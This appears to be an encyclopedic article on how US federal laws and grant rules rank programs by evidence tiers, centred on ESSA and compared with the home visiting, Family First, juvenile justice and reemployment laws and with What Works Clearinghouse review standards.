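# Tiered evidence standards in US federal law and grantmaking

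## What evidence tiers are and how they entered federal law

An evidence tier is a category that a US federal law or grant rule uses to rank programs by the kind and quality of research supporting them. Since about 2009, Congress and federal agencies have written tiers into the rules for schools, job services, juvenile justice and other fields, and have tied funding to them. The best-known tiers are in education law.

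Suppose one of the district's elementary schools is among the lowest-performing 5 percent of the schools in its state that receive Title I money, the main federal aid for schools with many children from low-income families. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 (ESSA), the main federal law on schools, requires the state to list that school for "comprehensive support and improvement" and the district to write a plan for it. The plan must include evidence-based interventions. An intervention is any program, practice or strategy that aims to help students. The district applies to the state for money to pay for the interventions. Under the U.S. Code's *School improvement* section, each state reserves 7 percent of its Title I money (more in some cases). It must send at least 95 percent of that reserve to districts or, where a district agrees, spend it on the district's behalf. The Government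 Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated in *Characteristics and Turnaround Strategies of Schools Identified for Comprehensive Support and Improvement* (2026) that these reserves totaled $1.29 billion for fiscal year 2024. It counted more than 6,900 schools on the states' lists in the 2022–23 school year, or 7.3 percent of all public schools.

If the district wants to spend its share of this reserve on a tutoring program, the program must be evidence-based. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, an intervention paid for from the reserve meets that standard only if at least one sound study found that it had a statistically significant effect on a relevant outcome. The study must be a randomized controlled trial, a quasi-experimental study or a correlational study with controls. For most other purposes in the law, a program can also qualify with a fourth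 kind of support, a reasoned argument from good research that it is likely to help, together with continuing work to examine its effects. These four kinds of support are the tiers, listed here from strongest to weakest. The test applies only to interventions, and GAO's *Education Could Enhance Oversight of School Improvement Activities* (2024) explained that the district may also spend the money on other activities it judges helpful.

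### The four kinds of support and their order

Researchers who study a program want to know how the same students would have done without it. Testing students before and after does not show this, because children change anyway. *Identifying and Implementing Educational Practices Supported by Rigorous Evidence* (2003), a guide from the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, gave two examples. Children in Even Start, a federal literacy program for disadvantaged families, improved markedly in school readiness, but so did the control group, and the program had no measurable effect. Teenagers in a Labor Department summer program lost half a grade level in reading, which would suggest harm in a before-and-after comparison, but similar teenagers outside the program lost a full grade level.

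In a randomized controlled trial, researchers randomly assign students to tutoring or to a control group. With enough students, this makes the two groups similar in every respect, even those nobody measured, such as how much a child wants to learn. If the tutored group later reads better, tutoring is the likely cause. Researchers can also randomly assign whole classrooms or schools.

A quasi-experimental study has no lottery. Researchers instead compare the tutored students with untutored students who resemble them, perhaps children in nearby schools with the same earlier scores and family incomes. The two groups may still differ in ways the researchers cannot see. The National Board for Education Sciences' *Policy Recommendation* (2007), a resolution by a federal advisory board, described an unusually clear example. A trial of Career Academies, small career-themed programs within schools,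 found no effect on high school graduation after eight years. When the same research team compared the participants with similar students in similar schools, the academies appeared to raise the graduation rate by over 30 percent. The participants had volunteered for the academies, unlike the students in the comparison schools. Closer matching helps a good deal. According to the 2003 guide, well-matched studies usually show correctly whether a program works, but they can badly misjudge the size of its effect. A true gain of 20 percentile points might be estimated as 40, or as 5.

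A correlational study with controls is less demanding to conduct. It relates the use of a program to outcomes, typically in existing records, and adjusts statistically for other differences between users and non-users, such as income or earlier scores. Researchers can adjust only for differences that were recorded. The National Board for Education Sciences warned that comparisons without close matching often give wrong answers even after such adjustment, and it wanted Congress to stop counting them as scientific support for a program. Eight years later, Congress created a separate tier for studies much like these.

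The reasoned-argument tier requires no finding about the program itself. A new tutoring company could cite trials of other one-on-one tutoring, explain why its own version should work similarly, and arrange to measure the results. In effect, the tier lets people try a program while they find out whether it works.

The tiers are ordered by how many rival explanations each research method can rule out, not by the size of the benefit or the chance that a program will work elsewhere. For example, the Quantum Opportunity Program, which gave disadvantaged high school students tutoring and other help, was tested in two randomized trials at several sites. It had sizeable effects at a few of them, including the original one in Philadelphia, and little or no effect at many others. Some education researchers also object to the prominence of trials because a trial can show that a program works without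 showing why.

The ranking came from medicine. More than two dozen comparison-group studies had suggested that hormone therapy cut the risk of heart disease in postmenopausal women by 35 to 50 percent. Two large randomized trials then found that it raised the risk. The Institute of Education Sciences cited this reversal to educators as the reason to rank randomized trials first.

### What "statistically significant" means

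Two groups of children will usually have different average scores, even if a lottery formed the groups and nobody received tutoring. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if one at least that large would appear by chance in less than 5 percent of studies when the program had no effect.

Whether a study can reach that mark depends heavily on its size. For a modestly effective program, the Institute of Education Sciences gave a rule of thumb of 300 students, with half in each group, or 50 to 60 schools if researchers assign whole schools. A trial that gives a program to two schools and withholds it from two others has a sample size of four, even if hundreds of children attend them.

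The term "statistically significant" misleads people in two ways. First, a significant effect can be small. A big enough study can detect a two-point gain on the SAT, the college entrance test, which is too small for a district to pay for. Second, a significant result can be luck. If 20 useless programs each went through a trial, about one would pass by chance. Chance can also produce misleading results within a single study when researchers compare many subgroups. In a large trial of aspirin for heart attacks, the drug worked well overall but seemed to do nothing for patients born under Libra or Gemini.

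The Education Department's 2003 guide reserved "strong" for programs with good results from trials in at least two typical school settings, because requiring a second trial cuts the chance that an ineffective program passes by luck from 1 in 20 to 1 in 400. ESSA, passed in 2015, requires only one study, so a program can hold the law's top rating on evidence that would have counted only as "possible" under the 2003 guide.

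### Two kinds of grant, and the clearinghouses

The federal government sent an estimated $1.1 trillion to state and local governments in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Grants to State and Local Governments* (2025). The school improvement reserve is about 0.1 percent of that. The effect an evidence rule can have on such funding depends on how the money is distributed.

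A formula grant, such as Title I, goes to every eligible state or district under a fixed rule. The U.S. Department of Education's *Grants and Programs* page lists population and poverty as typical factors in the formula. Because recipients don't compete for the money, Congress can use evidence only to limit what they buy with it. A competitive grant, which the department calls a discretionary grant, goes to applicants whom an agency selects on merit, so the agency can prefer those with better research behind them. The department explained in *Using Evidence to Strengthen Education Investments* (2023) that its competitions need more detailed definitions than the statute's because it has to distinguish between applicants when money is limited.

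Tiered-evidence grants make the fullest use of evidence tiers. GAO's *Tiered Evidence Grants* describes a model in which an agency makes small awards to test new ideas and large awards to spread programs with strong evidence, and requires independent evaluation of what it funds.

Most district officials cannot judge a study's methods themselves, so they rely on clearinghouses, which review studies against fixed standards and publish ratings. The Education Department runs the What Works Clearinghouse, and the Labor Department, the Justice Department and others run their own. Education officials told GAO that the What Works Clearinghouse does not rule on whether a program meets the legal definition of evidence-based, and that it has not reviewed every study that would qualify. A program's absence from the site is therefore little indication of its worth.

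### From a single standard to tiers

Congress began by trying to define good research in general. The Reading Excellence Act of 1998 included a definition of rigorous method that many researchers thought too strict (Education Week, 2002). The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, the school law that ESSA later replaced, made the approach central. It used the phrase "scientifically based research" more than 100 times (Viadero, 2007, *'Scientific' Label in Law Stirs Debate*), and educators were supposed to rely on such research in choosing everything from reading lessons to anti-drug programs.

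The definition, as it stood in the U.S. Code (2011), listed the features of sound research: systematic methods, adequate analysis, reliable measurement, experimental or quasi-experimental designs with a preference for random assignment, enough detail for others to build on, and peer review. It did not require that the research found a benefit, or specify how closely a study must match the program that a district buys on the basis of that study. The law also had a separate definition for reading, and Education Week (2004) pointed out that only the general definition stated a preference about study design.

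Sparks (2010) reported in *Hill Study Hints at ESEA Evidence Definition* that the Education Department had never issued regulations on how a district could prove that its reforms were scientifically based, and that enforcement was spotty as a result. Grover Whitehurst, the first director of the Institute of Education Sciences, told her that the school improvement programs had no functional evidence requirements at all.

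Part of the reason was a shortage of research. *Better Evidence, Better Choices, Better Schools* (Fleischman, Scott and Sargrad, 2016) described the old standard as thumbs-up or thumbs-down, meaning that a study either counted or did not. Few of the school improvement programs in common use had been tested in a trial or a good quasi-experimental study, and many of those that had been tested showed no consistent benefit. Districts that read the law strictly therefore had very few programs to choose from. Vendors freely claimed that their programs met the standard, and a district that read the law loosely could accept nearly any of these claims.

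The standard also lost credibility through Reading First, a $1 billion-a-year program that required states to use reading methods with scientific support. In reports from 2006 onward, the department's inspector general said that officials may have steered the grant process toward particular reading programs and shut out others, including some with solid research support. Viadero found that the 2007 proposals to fix the standard conflicted. Leaders of the House education committee proposed dropping the preference for randomized trials. Two senators proposed bonus points for schools that used "research-proven" programs, meaning programs with at least two controlled studies of a minimum size. The National Board for Education Sciences adopted its resolution calling for a tighter definition that October. Congress did not rewrite the law until 2015.

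Another way to handle the shortage was to grade the evidence. The 2003 guide had already done this informally with its "strong" and "possible" labels. From 2009, the Obama administration built grading into grant competitions. GAO identified five tiered-evidence grant programs that agencies set up before 2013. The most important for school law was the $650 million Investing in Innovation Fund (i3), which based the size of an award on the strength of the applicant's evidence.

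The grades soon spread beyond i3. In a nonbinding 2010 report, the Senate Appropriations Committee urged the Education Department to steer school improvement money toward programs that met i3's two most stringent standards. By January 2015, the department's general rules for competitive grants already let it favor applications with strong or moderate evidence. That month it added a lower grade, "evidence of promise", explaining in its *Direct Grant Programs and Definitions That Apply to Department Regulations* (2015) that research on what works in education was still developing.

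In December 2015 Congress passed ESSA. Sparks (2016) reported in *NCLB Rewrite Sets New Path on School Research* that its top three tiers follow the i3 model. The reasoned argument was added below them as a fourth tier. Whitehurst welcomed the retreat from the old law, which he thought was wrong to demand research that did not exist and to make Congress the judge of what research is. But Johannes Bos of the American Institutes of Research, a specialist in randomized trials, told Sparks that it would be easy to cherry-pick studies to support whatever one already wanted to do. The risk is real because a single favorable study is enough and ESSA leaves most of the judging to the states.

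Several laws of 2018 carried the idea into other fields. Results for America, a nonprofit that promotes the use of evidence in government, lists separate definitions for preventive services to families, juvenile justice and a program that helps unemployed people back to work. Definitions differ enough between laws that the same evidence may qualify a program as "evidence-based" under one and not another. America Forward's *Setting the Right Standard* (2026) calls ESSA's definition relatively loose because it admits programs with only preliminary research. It favors the far stricter definition for reemployment services, under which states may still try less-tested approaches if they evaluate them rigorously. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act, which became law in January 2019, concerns how agencies plan their research and does not rank programs.

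## Writing a definition of "evidence-based" into a statute

A drafter has to decide how many tiers to create, how many studies a program needs, whether unfavorable studies count against it, which outcomes matter, whether the benefit must last, and whether Congress or an agency writes the detailed test. Congress has made these choices differently in almost every field.

Five laws show the range of programs involved. ESSA covers schools. The home visiting law of 2010, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Maternal, Infant, and Early Childhood Home Visiting Programs*, pays for nurses, social workers and other trained staff to help pregnant women and parents of young children at home. The Family First Prevention Services Act of 2018, now part of the U.S. Code's *State plan for foster care and adoption assistance*, pays for services that may keep children out of foster care. The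 Juvenile Justice Reform Act of 2018 added definitions to the U.S. Code chapter on preventing youth crime. A budget law of the same year, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Grants to States for Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessments*, set the rules for reemployment services, which help people on unemployment benefits find work.

| Choice | ESSA | Home visiting | Family First | Juvenile justice | Reemployment services |
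|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Four: strong, moderate, promising, demonstrates a rationale | One, plus a limited allowance for "promising and new" approaches | Three: well-supported, supported, promising | Two: evidence-based, promising | Two: high, moderate; other programs must be under evaluation |
| Studies for the top tier | At least one randomized controlled trial | No number | At least two, randomized if available | No number | Labor Department decides |
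| Unfavorable studies | No rule | No rule | "Overall weight of evidence" must favor the program | No rule | No rule |
| Outcomes | "Student outcomes or other relevant outcomes" | Listed areas, such as newborn health and school readiness | Important child and parent outcomes on validated measures | Outcomes "relevant to juvenile justice" | Fewer weeks on benefits through better employment |
| Lasting benefit | No rule | "Sustained", for randomized trials only | One year after treatment for the top tier, six months for the middle tier | No rule | No rule |
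| Author of the detailed test | Congress | Department of Health and Human Services, after public comment | Congress, with study review left to the department | Congress, in general terms | Labor Department |

### How many tiers, and what the lowest one admits

The home visiting law has a single evidence-based level, which a program model can reach through randomized trials or quasi-experimental studies. This is simple to administer, but a model with five good trials gains nothing over a model with one quasi-experimental study. The law also requires a model to have existed for at least three years and to have ties to a national organization or a university. These conditions have little to do with research results, and they shut out most homegrown programs.

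A law with more tiers can reward better evidence and still leave room for newer programs, but its lowest tier carries the same legal label as its highest. Family First reduces this problem by setting a fairly high minimum. Even a "promising" practice must have beaten the alternative in a study with a control group, and independent reviewers must have judged that study well designed and well executed.

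ESSA's minimum is much lower. Its lowest tier, "demonstrates a rationale", requires "ongoing efforts to examine the effects" of a program, but the U.S. Code does not specify who must examine the effects, how, or by when, or whether the results must be published. In America Forward's view, essentially any program can qualify, and the field has come to treat the examination requirement as a formality.

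The other four laws also allow less-tested programs, but with stricter evaluation requirements. A "promising" juvenile justice program must undergo a rigorous study. A new home visiting approach must be evaluated through a "well-designed and rigorous process". States must have an evaluation under way for any reemployment program without a high or moderate rating. Under Family First, a state must plan a rigorous evaluation of every practice it pays for, though the department can waive this requirement for a well-supported practice.

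One argument for keeping ESSA's lowest tier, made in an opinion article in Education Week (2021), is that no rigorous studies exist for many things schools commonly buy and seem to need, such as systems for tracking student data. If districts could spend Title I money only on tested programs, they would face the same shortage of such programs that undermined the No Child Left Behind standard. Because Congress excluded the lowest tier only from school improvement money, "evidence-based" has two meanings in the same statute. A new tutoring program with a good rationale is evidence-based if a district pays for it from its ordinary Title I grant, but not if the money comes from the school improvement reserve.

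### One study or several

ESSA requires only "at least 1" favorable trial for its top rating, "strong evidence," and its definition has no clause about later trials that find no benefit or find harm. A program could therefore keep that rating because of one good result decades ago, despite a string of failures since.

Luck makes this worse. A useless program with a 1 in 20 chance of passing any one study has a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, of passing at least one of ten. Something similar happens within a single study that measures many outcomes, although the chance is smaller when the outcomes move together, as test scores do. Searching through results until one is significant is called "p-hacking". Journals also prefer to publish positive findings, so the studies a district can find are skewed toward favorable results.

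America Forward cites a 2024 study by Ginsberg and colleagues of one large school district. Most of the district's school improvement spending would have met the single-study rule, but the wider research did not support many of the programs it paid for. The study covers only one district, but the law's wording would lead one to expect this gap.

The Education Week article also said that ESSA can distort choices in favor of less-studied programs, whether or not they are more promising. A program with ten studies usually has mixed results, but it gets the same rating under the statute as a program with one favorable study. A district official comparing the two may well prefer the one with no unfavorable results.

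The top tier of the Family First Prevention Services Act requires at least two sound studies. At every tier, if researchers have studied a practice more than once, "the overall weight of evidence" must support its benefits. The law also bars a practice if research suggests a risk of harm out of proportion to its likely benefits, or if case records point to severe or frequent harm that the treatment probably caused.

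Results for America's *Federal, State and Local Evidence Definitions* (2025) collects other wordings from state laws. Mississippi's 2014 statute denies the label "evidence-based" to a program with an "equivalent or more probative" body of rigorous research showing that it does not work. One weak contrary study would therefore not disqualify a well-supported program. But the clause does not apply to Mississippi's "promising" tier, so a program with one favorable trial and several unfavorable ones can still be promising. Minnesota's budget department has separate ratings for programs with mixed effects, no effect and proven harm. None of the five federal laws has a tier for programs that good research has shown do not work.

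If a law counts unfavorable studies, somebody has to find all the research on a program and judge it as a whole, and few school districts can do that. A single-study rule is much easier to apply because an official needs only one paper. Congress could set the harder test in Family First because it also ordered the Department of Health and Human Services to run a clearinghouse for it. ESSA has no equivalent, since the What Works Clearinghouse does not apply the legal definition.

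### Which outcomes, and for how long

ESSA accepts an effect on "student outcomes or other relevant outcomes". A short-lived gain on one reading measure can qualify a program as evidence-based, even if the program never raises reading achievement.

The home visiting law lists six areas of improvement, including maternal and newborn health, child injuries and maltreatment, school readiness, and families' economic self-sufficiency. A grant recipient that could not show improvement in at least four of these areas after three years had to write a corrective plan, and the department must end the grant if nothing improves. This check usefully complements the evidence test because it does not depend on old studies done somewhere else.

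Family First requires "meaningful improvements in validated measures of important child and parent outcomes" and gives mental health, substance abuse and child safety as examples. The word "meaningful" should exclude effects that are real but tiny, although the statute does not set a minimum size. The two upper tiers also require studies done in an ordinary care setting, because a treatment can do well in a university clinic and badly in a county agency.

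The reemployment law is the narrowest. States may use the money only for programs that have been shown to reduce weeks on unemployment benefits "by improving employment outcomes". That condition matters because a program could also shorten claims by requiring enough appointments and paperwork to drive people off benefits.

The juvenile justice definition does not mention statistical significance, but it requires a clear theory of why the program works, effectiveness when staff deliver the program as designed, a detailed description of results "in a particular population, whether urban or rural", and the ability to repeat the program elsewhere and expand it. It offers more than ESSA to a drafter concerned about whether results will carry over to new places, because ESSA has no clause on population or setting. However, terms such as "proven effective" have no measurable threshold, so much depends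 on who applies them.

Only two of the five laws require a benefit to last. Family First requires it to last six months after treatment ends for the middle tier and a year for the top tier. The home visiting law requires results to be "sustained", without specifying a duration, and published in a peer-reviewed journal, but it applies both conditions only to randomized trials and not to quasi-experimental studies. The better research design therefore has to meet more conditions, which is an odd incentive.

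The department had to define "sustained." According to the federal youth.gov page *Maternal, Infant, and Early Childhood Home Visiting Program*, it took the word to mean at least one year after a family enrolls. That is a weaker test than Family First's. In a two-year program, an effect one year after enrollment occurs while the visits are still under way, so it is little evidence of what remains when they stop.

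Longer follow-up costs more, gives participants more time to drop out, and makes new programs wait years to qualify. A law that requires lasting benefits therefore needs another way to admit new programs in the meantime.

### Copying the ESSA definition

In 2018 Congress rewrote the main law on career and technical education, which covers job-related courses in high schools and colleges. The law uses the ESSA definition of "evidence-based", citing "section 8101(21)(A)" of the federal school law. That citation includes all four tiers but omits subparagraph (B), which keeps the lowest tier out of school improvement spending. A rationale and some ongoing examination of effects are therefore enough wherever the career education law uses the term. The law also created a national grant competition to find, support and evaluate "evidence-based and innovative" strategies, according to the Congressional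 Research Service's *Reauthorization of the Perkins Act in the 115th Congress* (2018).

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal law on job training, has no definition of "evidence-based". A Stronger Workforce for America Act, a bill in the 2023–24 Congress, would have added one modeled directly on ESSA's. The bill had support from both parties in both chambers and came close to passing. Sharing a definition was sensible because many organizations work in both education and job training and would otherwise have to learn two.

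In January 2026, America Forward and Results for America published a brief by Chase Sackett urging Congress not to copy ESSA the next time it takes up the law. Both organizations advocate evidence-based funding. America Forward leads a coalition of more than 100 nonprofits, some of which could presumably gain from rules that favor well-studied programs, and Results for America says it has helped steer $498 billion toward proven programs since 2012. Sackett helped coordinate the work on ESSA's evidence definition while at the Education Department, so he has experience putting into practice the definition he criticizes.

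Besides the single-study rule and the weak bottom tier, the brief's objections include that education has more than one definition. The Education Department applies a stricter regulation than ESSA to its competitive grants, so a program's tier can depend on which grant pays for it. Copying the statute would invite the same split in job training, where three departments already use three definitions. The Education, Labor, and Health and Human Services clearinghouses have each reviewed Year Up, a training program for young adults, and all three noted good results. But they don't always agree on methods. A quasi-experimental study can earn the top rating from the Labor Department's clearinghouse but only a lower one from the Education Department's What Works Clearinghouse.

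Sackett's model definition has two tiers. "Strong" evidence means at least two well-run trials, or one large trial at several sites, with similar people in a similar setting. "Moderate" evidence means one trial or one good quasi-experimental study. Both tiers require a substantial and lasting benefit, judged on the full body of research. Few job training programs would probably qualify at first under a definition like this.

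Under the brief's proposal, programs that fall short could qualify as "evidence-building programs" if they have a reasonable hypothesis backed by some research and commit to rigorous evaluation. ESSA's two lowest tiers would in effect move from "evidence-based" to this category. Results for America had already proposed the term, and Maryland's budget department uses "evidence-building" for a program that plans a trial or quasi-experimental study of one of its main components.

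The main benefit is honest labeling. A state could still pay for an untested program, but nobody could present it as evidence-based. The entry requirement is, if anything, looser than ESSA's, since a case study can be enough to support the hypothesis. The evaluation requirement that follows is stricter, but a program can satisfy it with a pilot or feasibility study, as long as this is "designed to lead to" a later study of whether the program works. The model text sets no deadline for that later study, so a program could stay in the evidence-building category for years, and the label would become more like the rubber stamp that the brief criticizes.

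### Congress or the agency

The reemployment law gives an agency the most freedom, because it lets the Secretary of Labor define "high causal evidence rating" and "moderate causal evidence rating". The department based its definition on its own clearinghouse, where, according to Results for America, "high" means that reviewers are confident that the program alone caused the measured effect. The rating applies to the study, and a flawless trial that found no benefit would also earn it, so the statute separately requires a "demonstrated capacity to improve employment and earnings outcomes".

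Leaving the methods to the department lets it update them without waiting for Congress. America Forward sees merit in this but warns that the rules could be ineffective or could change confusingly from one administration to the next. The department requires more than one study for its top level, but it does not weigh unfavorable studies or ask whether the benefits last, and Congress did not tell it to do either.

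In the home visiting law, Congress chose the research designs and outcomes, then told the Department of Health and Human Services to set the remaining criteria through an open process with public comment. *HHS Criteria for Evidence-Based Models*, from HomVEE, the department's review of home visiting research, lists the resulting criteria. A model qualifies if one sound study finds significant benefits in at least two of eight outcome areas, or if two studies of different groups of families find a benefit in the same area. Congress had not set a required number of studies, and the department used that freedom to add some protection against chance findings.

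Family First has the most precise text of the five, but it still left the department a great deal to decide. The statute requires studies to be "well-designed and well-executed" without defining those terms, so a handbook for the clearinghouse's reviewers fills in the details. In *The Statute Provides More Flexibility for Review* (2026), a brief from the department's own planning office, Abbott, Allen and colleagues found the handbook stricter than the law in many places. The handbook excludes studies from before 1990, which rules out the original trials of some programs. It accepts only randomized trials and quasi-experimental studies even for the "promising" tier, where the statute allows "some form of control". It also uses the more cautious of two standard limits on how many participants may drop out of a study. Many of these rules are common practice at other federal clearinghouses.

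Abbott and colleagues want the department to use the flexibility Congress left it, because states have been slow to take up the money. At the end of fiscal year 2023, 29 of the 48 states and other jurisdictions with approved plans for prevention services had not yet claimed any federal reimbursement. Only about a fifth of the programs in the clearinghouse have its top rating. These figures don't show that the handbook is responsible for the slow uptake. States have up to two years to file claims, and the brief lists other obstacles, including paperwork, staffing and the cost of evaluations.

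The department has also shown how quickly an agency can move. The handbook generally excludes services that consist only of medication, but in February 2026 the clearinghouse gave its top rating to three drugs for opioid addiction. It did so through a fast-track review that relied on their approval by the Food and Drug Administration. Congress would have had to pass a law to do the same. An administration with less interest in evidence could use the same freedom to approve programs that don't work.

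ESSA shows the opposite risk. In 2015 Congress set the required number of studies at one, and it has not rewritten the law since. The Education Department could have tried to apply its stricter competitive-grant rules to formula grants, but according to America Forward, legal, political and practical considerations weighed against it. So one study, which the text presents as a minimum, became the standard districts have to meet. Family First's numbers remained a minimum because Congress put a clearinghouse in charge of applying them, and the clearinghouse added its own requirements. Precise wording seems to matter less than whether someone other than the recipient applies it.

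It makes sense, then, for Congress to decide the policy questions: which outcomes count, whether unfavorable studies count, and what an untested program must do in return for public money. An agency can set technical rules, such as limits on how many participants may drop out of a study, and revise them as methods improve. America Forward favors roughly the same division. It wants the statute to specify the number of tiers, the duty to weigh all the evidence, and the difference between evidence-based and evidence-building programs.

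The House's *Evidence-Based Grantmaking Act* (2026), H.R. 7025, a bill now before the House, sets no tiers and would leave agencies to define "evidence-based" themselves. Representative Rudy Yakym of Indiana introduced it on January 13, 2026, with five cosponsors from both parties, and it went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Under the bill's December 2025 text, 15 agencies would have to give priority to applicants that use evidence-based practices, and grant recipients would have to use such practices in any services the money funds. The White House budget office would have a year to issue guidance, and each agency would then have another year to write its own definition, after public comment. Agencies would have to start using their systems for identifying applicants that use evidence-based practices five years after the bill became law.

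Letting agencies write their own definitions is appealing because the bill covers the Department of Transportation, the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose grants have little in common. The sponsors evidently expect the definitions to diverge, since the budget office would have to report on whether agencies were applying the law in "similar or divergent manners" and recommend where to align them. A greater danger than divergence is that all the definitions will be weak. The bill requires them to be consistent with federal evaluation standards, but those standards govern how agencies conduct evaluations and don't set a minimum amount of evidence for a program. Every recipient would have to use evidence-based practices, so an agency in a field with few good studies would have a strong reason to adopt a definition at least as loose as ESSA's lowest tier.

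## Deciding which tier a program belongs in

Assigning a program a tier requires judging the studies of it. ESSA calls for a "well-designed and well-implemented" study but defines neither term. The working rules are in the What Works Clearinghouse handbook (2022), now in Version 5.0, and in 34 CFR 77.1, a regulation the Education Department uses to judge competitive grant applications. The department founded the Clearinghouse in 2002 to help schools find the "scientifically based research" that No Child Left Behind required. Since 2019 the Clearinghouse has also put tier labels on its reviews, using the regulation's criteria, so a label can be lower than the tier a district could claim under the statute.

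### Finding the studies and checking the design

For a report on a whole program, Clearinghouse staff search ERIC, the department's database of education research, and then other databases, research firms' websites, registries of planned studies, and the reference lists of the studies they find. The handbook tells them not to limit the search to published studies, because that would tilt the results toward favorable findings. A review of a single study involves no search. It can begin because a grant applicant cited the study, and an applicant will naturally cite a favorable one.

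Reviewers first discard ineligible studies. A study must be public, available in English and no more than 20 years old, and most of its participants must live in the United States or one of five other mainly English-speaking countries.

The study's design then limits the rating it can receive. The top research rating, meeting the Clearinghouse's standards "without reservations", is open to randomized controlled trials, regression discontinuity studies (in which a cutoff score decides who gets help) and single-case studies (in which researchers start and stop a program while closely tracking a few pupils). A quasi-experimental study can at best meet the standards "with reservations". Before-and-after studies with no comparison group are ineligible.

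Reviewers also reject a study if the two groups differ completely in something besides the program. If one school tutors its pupils and two other schools don't, any difference in scores could come from the first school's principal or its neighborhood. Giving tutoring to pupils with birthdays in the first half of the year does not count as random assignment, because the pupils were not chosen purely by chance.

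### Checking who dropped out and whether the groups were alike

A trial can lose the benefit of random assignment through attrition, the loss of participants before researchers measure the outcome. The What Works Clearinghouse explained in an earlier paper on attrition that the groups have to be equivalent at the end as well as the start. If weaker readers leave the tutoring group, the group's average score will rise even if the tutoring has no effect.

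The handbook sets limits on participant loss that combine the overall rate with the gap between the two groups' rates. Suppose a trial assigns 100 pupils to tutoring and 100 to a control group, and 10 tutored and 20 untutored pupils never take the final test. The overall loss is 15 percent and the gap is 10 percentage points. If the program might have influenced who left, reviewers apply a cautious limit, which allows a gap of 5.9 points at 15 percent overall loss, and the trial fails. If pupils probably left for unrelated reasons, such as a family moving house, reviewers apply an optimistic limit of 10.7 points, and the trial passes. Reviewers who can't decide must use the cautious limit, which no trial with more than 57 percent overall loss can meet.

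The choice of attrition limit can therefore decide a trial's rating, and that choice depends on a judgment about why people left. Even so, fixed limits make reviews more predictable, and other agencies have adopted them. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, uses the Clearinghouse's attrition standards in its review of teen pregnancy prevention programs (Office of Population Affairs, 2023).

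A trial with too much attrition can still meet the standards with reservations, but it must then pass the same check for starting differences between groups that applies to every quasi-experimental study. Reviewers measure these differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores vary. A gain of 0.25 standard deviation would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. A starting gap of up to 0.05 is acceptable without adjustment. A gap between 0.05 and 0.25 is acceptable if the researchers adjust for it statistically, and a larger gap disqualifies the result. The check covers only measured characteristics, usually earlier test scores, so even a perfectly matched quasi-experimental study can't earn the top research rating.

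### Checking the outcomes and giving a rating

Under the handbook, reviewers check outcome measures early, because they stop reviewing a study that has no acceptable measure. A test must plausibly measure what it claims to measure, give consistent scores, and work the same way for both groups. It must not favor the program's own pupils, as a vocabulary test would if it used words from the tutoring sessions. In subjects with many established tests, the Clearinghouse also ignores tests created by the program's developer or the study's authors when it rates a single study's results.

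The rating normally depends on the scores of all the pupils in the study when the program ends. Results for subgroups and from later follow-ups are supplementary, and in a single-study review they cannot earn a tier by themselves. This prevents a failed trial from earning a tier because of a chance result in one subgroup. It also means that a program usually keeps its rating even if its gains fade within a year.

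A study that reports many outcomes is more likely to get a good result by chance. Earlier versions of the handbook rated a study by its best main finding, so they used a statistical correction for the number of tests. Version 5.0 instead averages the main findings within each area, such as reading comprehension, and tests the average once. This accounts for chance results within an area but not across areas, so a study that measures reading, math, attendance and behavior still has several chances of a good result. The Clearinghouse lists the study under its best rating in any area.

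The review ends with a research rating and an effectiveness rating. The research rating, like the Labor Department's, concerns only how well the researchers did their work. The effectiveness rating concerns what they found:

- **Strong:** a statistically significant average benefit, mostly from findings that meet the standards without reservations, in a sample of at least 350 people at more than one site.
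- **Moderate:** the same benefit and sample, but mostly from findings that meet the standards with reservations.
- **Promising:** a significant benefit from one site or from too small a sample.
- **Uncertain effects:** no significant average effect.
- **Negative effects:** a significant average harm.

In reports on whole programs, 20 people at several sites can be enough for "moderate" if the findings meet the standards without reservations. This exception seems to exist mainly for single-case studies, which rarely involve more than a handful of pupils each.

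### The rule for competitive grants

The regulation, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions that apply to all Department programs*, gives a grant applicant three ways to show strong evidence. The applicant can cite a Clearinghouse practice guide, which recommends teaching methods, or a Clearinghouse report on the program. Or it can cite a single experimental study that meets four conditions. The study must meet Clearinghouse standards without reservations, find at least one significant benefit on a relevant outcome, have no "overriding" significant negative effects, and include at least 350 people at more than one site. Several smaller studies can meet the last condition together, but only if each meets the other three.

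For strong evidence, the people and settings in the research must also overlap with those the applicant plans to serve. For moderate evidence, only the people or the settings must overlap, and a quasi-experimental study is enough. Promising evidence doesn't require a minimum sample size and can come from a correlational study with statistical controls. The department can assess a study itself under the Version 5.0 standards, which matters when the Clearinghouse has few reviewers.

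These conditions fix several weaknesses of the ESSA text. A trial in one unusually well-run school can't reach the top tier, and significant harm can count against a program. But the harm must be to a relevant outcome, which the regulation defines as one the program is "designed to improve". If a reading program takes time from math lessons and math scores fall, the fall apparently would not block the program's rating.

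In 2024 the department added schools to the regulation's list of what counts as a site, which had named states, counties, cities, districts and college campuses. A trial in several schools of one district therefore clearly qualifies as multisite, although it provides little evidence of how the program would do in another district. The amendment also extended the bar on overriding negative effects to the promising tier. The lowest tier, "demonstrates a rationale", now requires citations of high-quality research. Unlike ESSA's, the regulation's definition of that tier does not mention ongoing efforts to examine the program's effects.

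It is less clear how far the regulation matters outside grant competitions. The Institute of Education Sciences' *What Is an Evidence-Based Practice?* presents it as further defining ESSA's phrase "well-designed and well-implemented", which might mean that a 200-pupil trial is not strong evidence even outside those competitions. But in 2023 the U.S. Department of Education called its framework an "optional" guide for the education community. REL Midwest's *Aligning Evidence-based Clearinghouses with ESSA*, a chart from one of the department's regional research laboratories, is stricter and lists a favorable finding without a large multisite sample as promising. A district that relies on the chart will therefore classify such a finding differently from one that relies on the statute.

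### Evidence for ESSA at Johns Hopkins

Many educators instead use Evidence for ESSA, a private clearinghouse website that the Center for Research and Reform in Education at Johns Hopkins University has run since 2017. It aims to rate every program in general use in the subjects it covers. Its *Standards and Procedures* (2026), the third version of its rules, took effect in June. Like the regulation, this version requires 350 students and at least two schools for strong and moderate ratings, but it differs from the Clearinghouse on other points.

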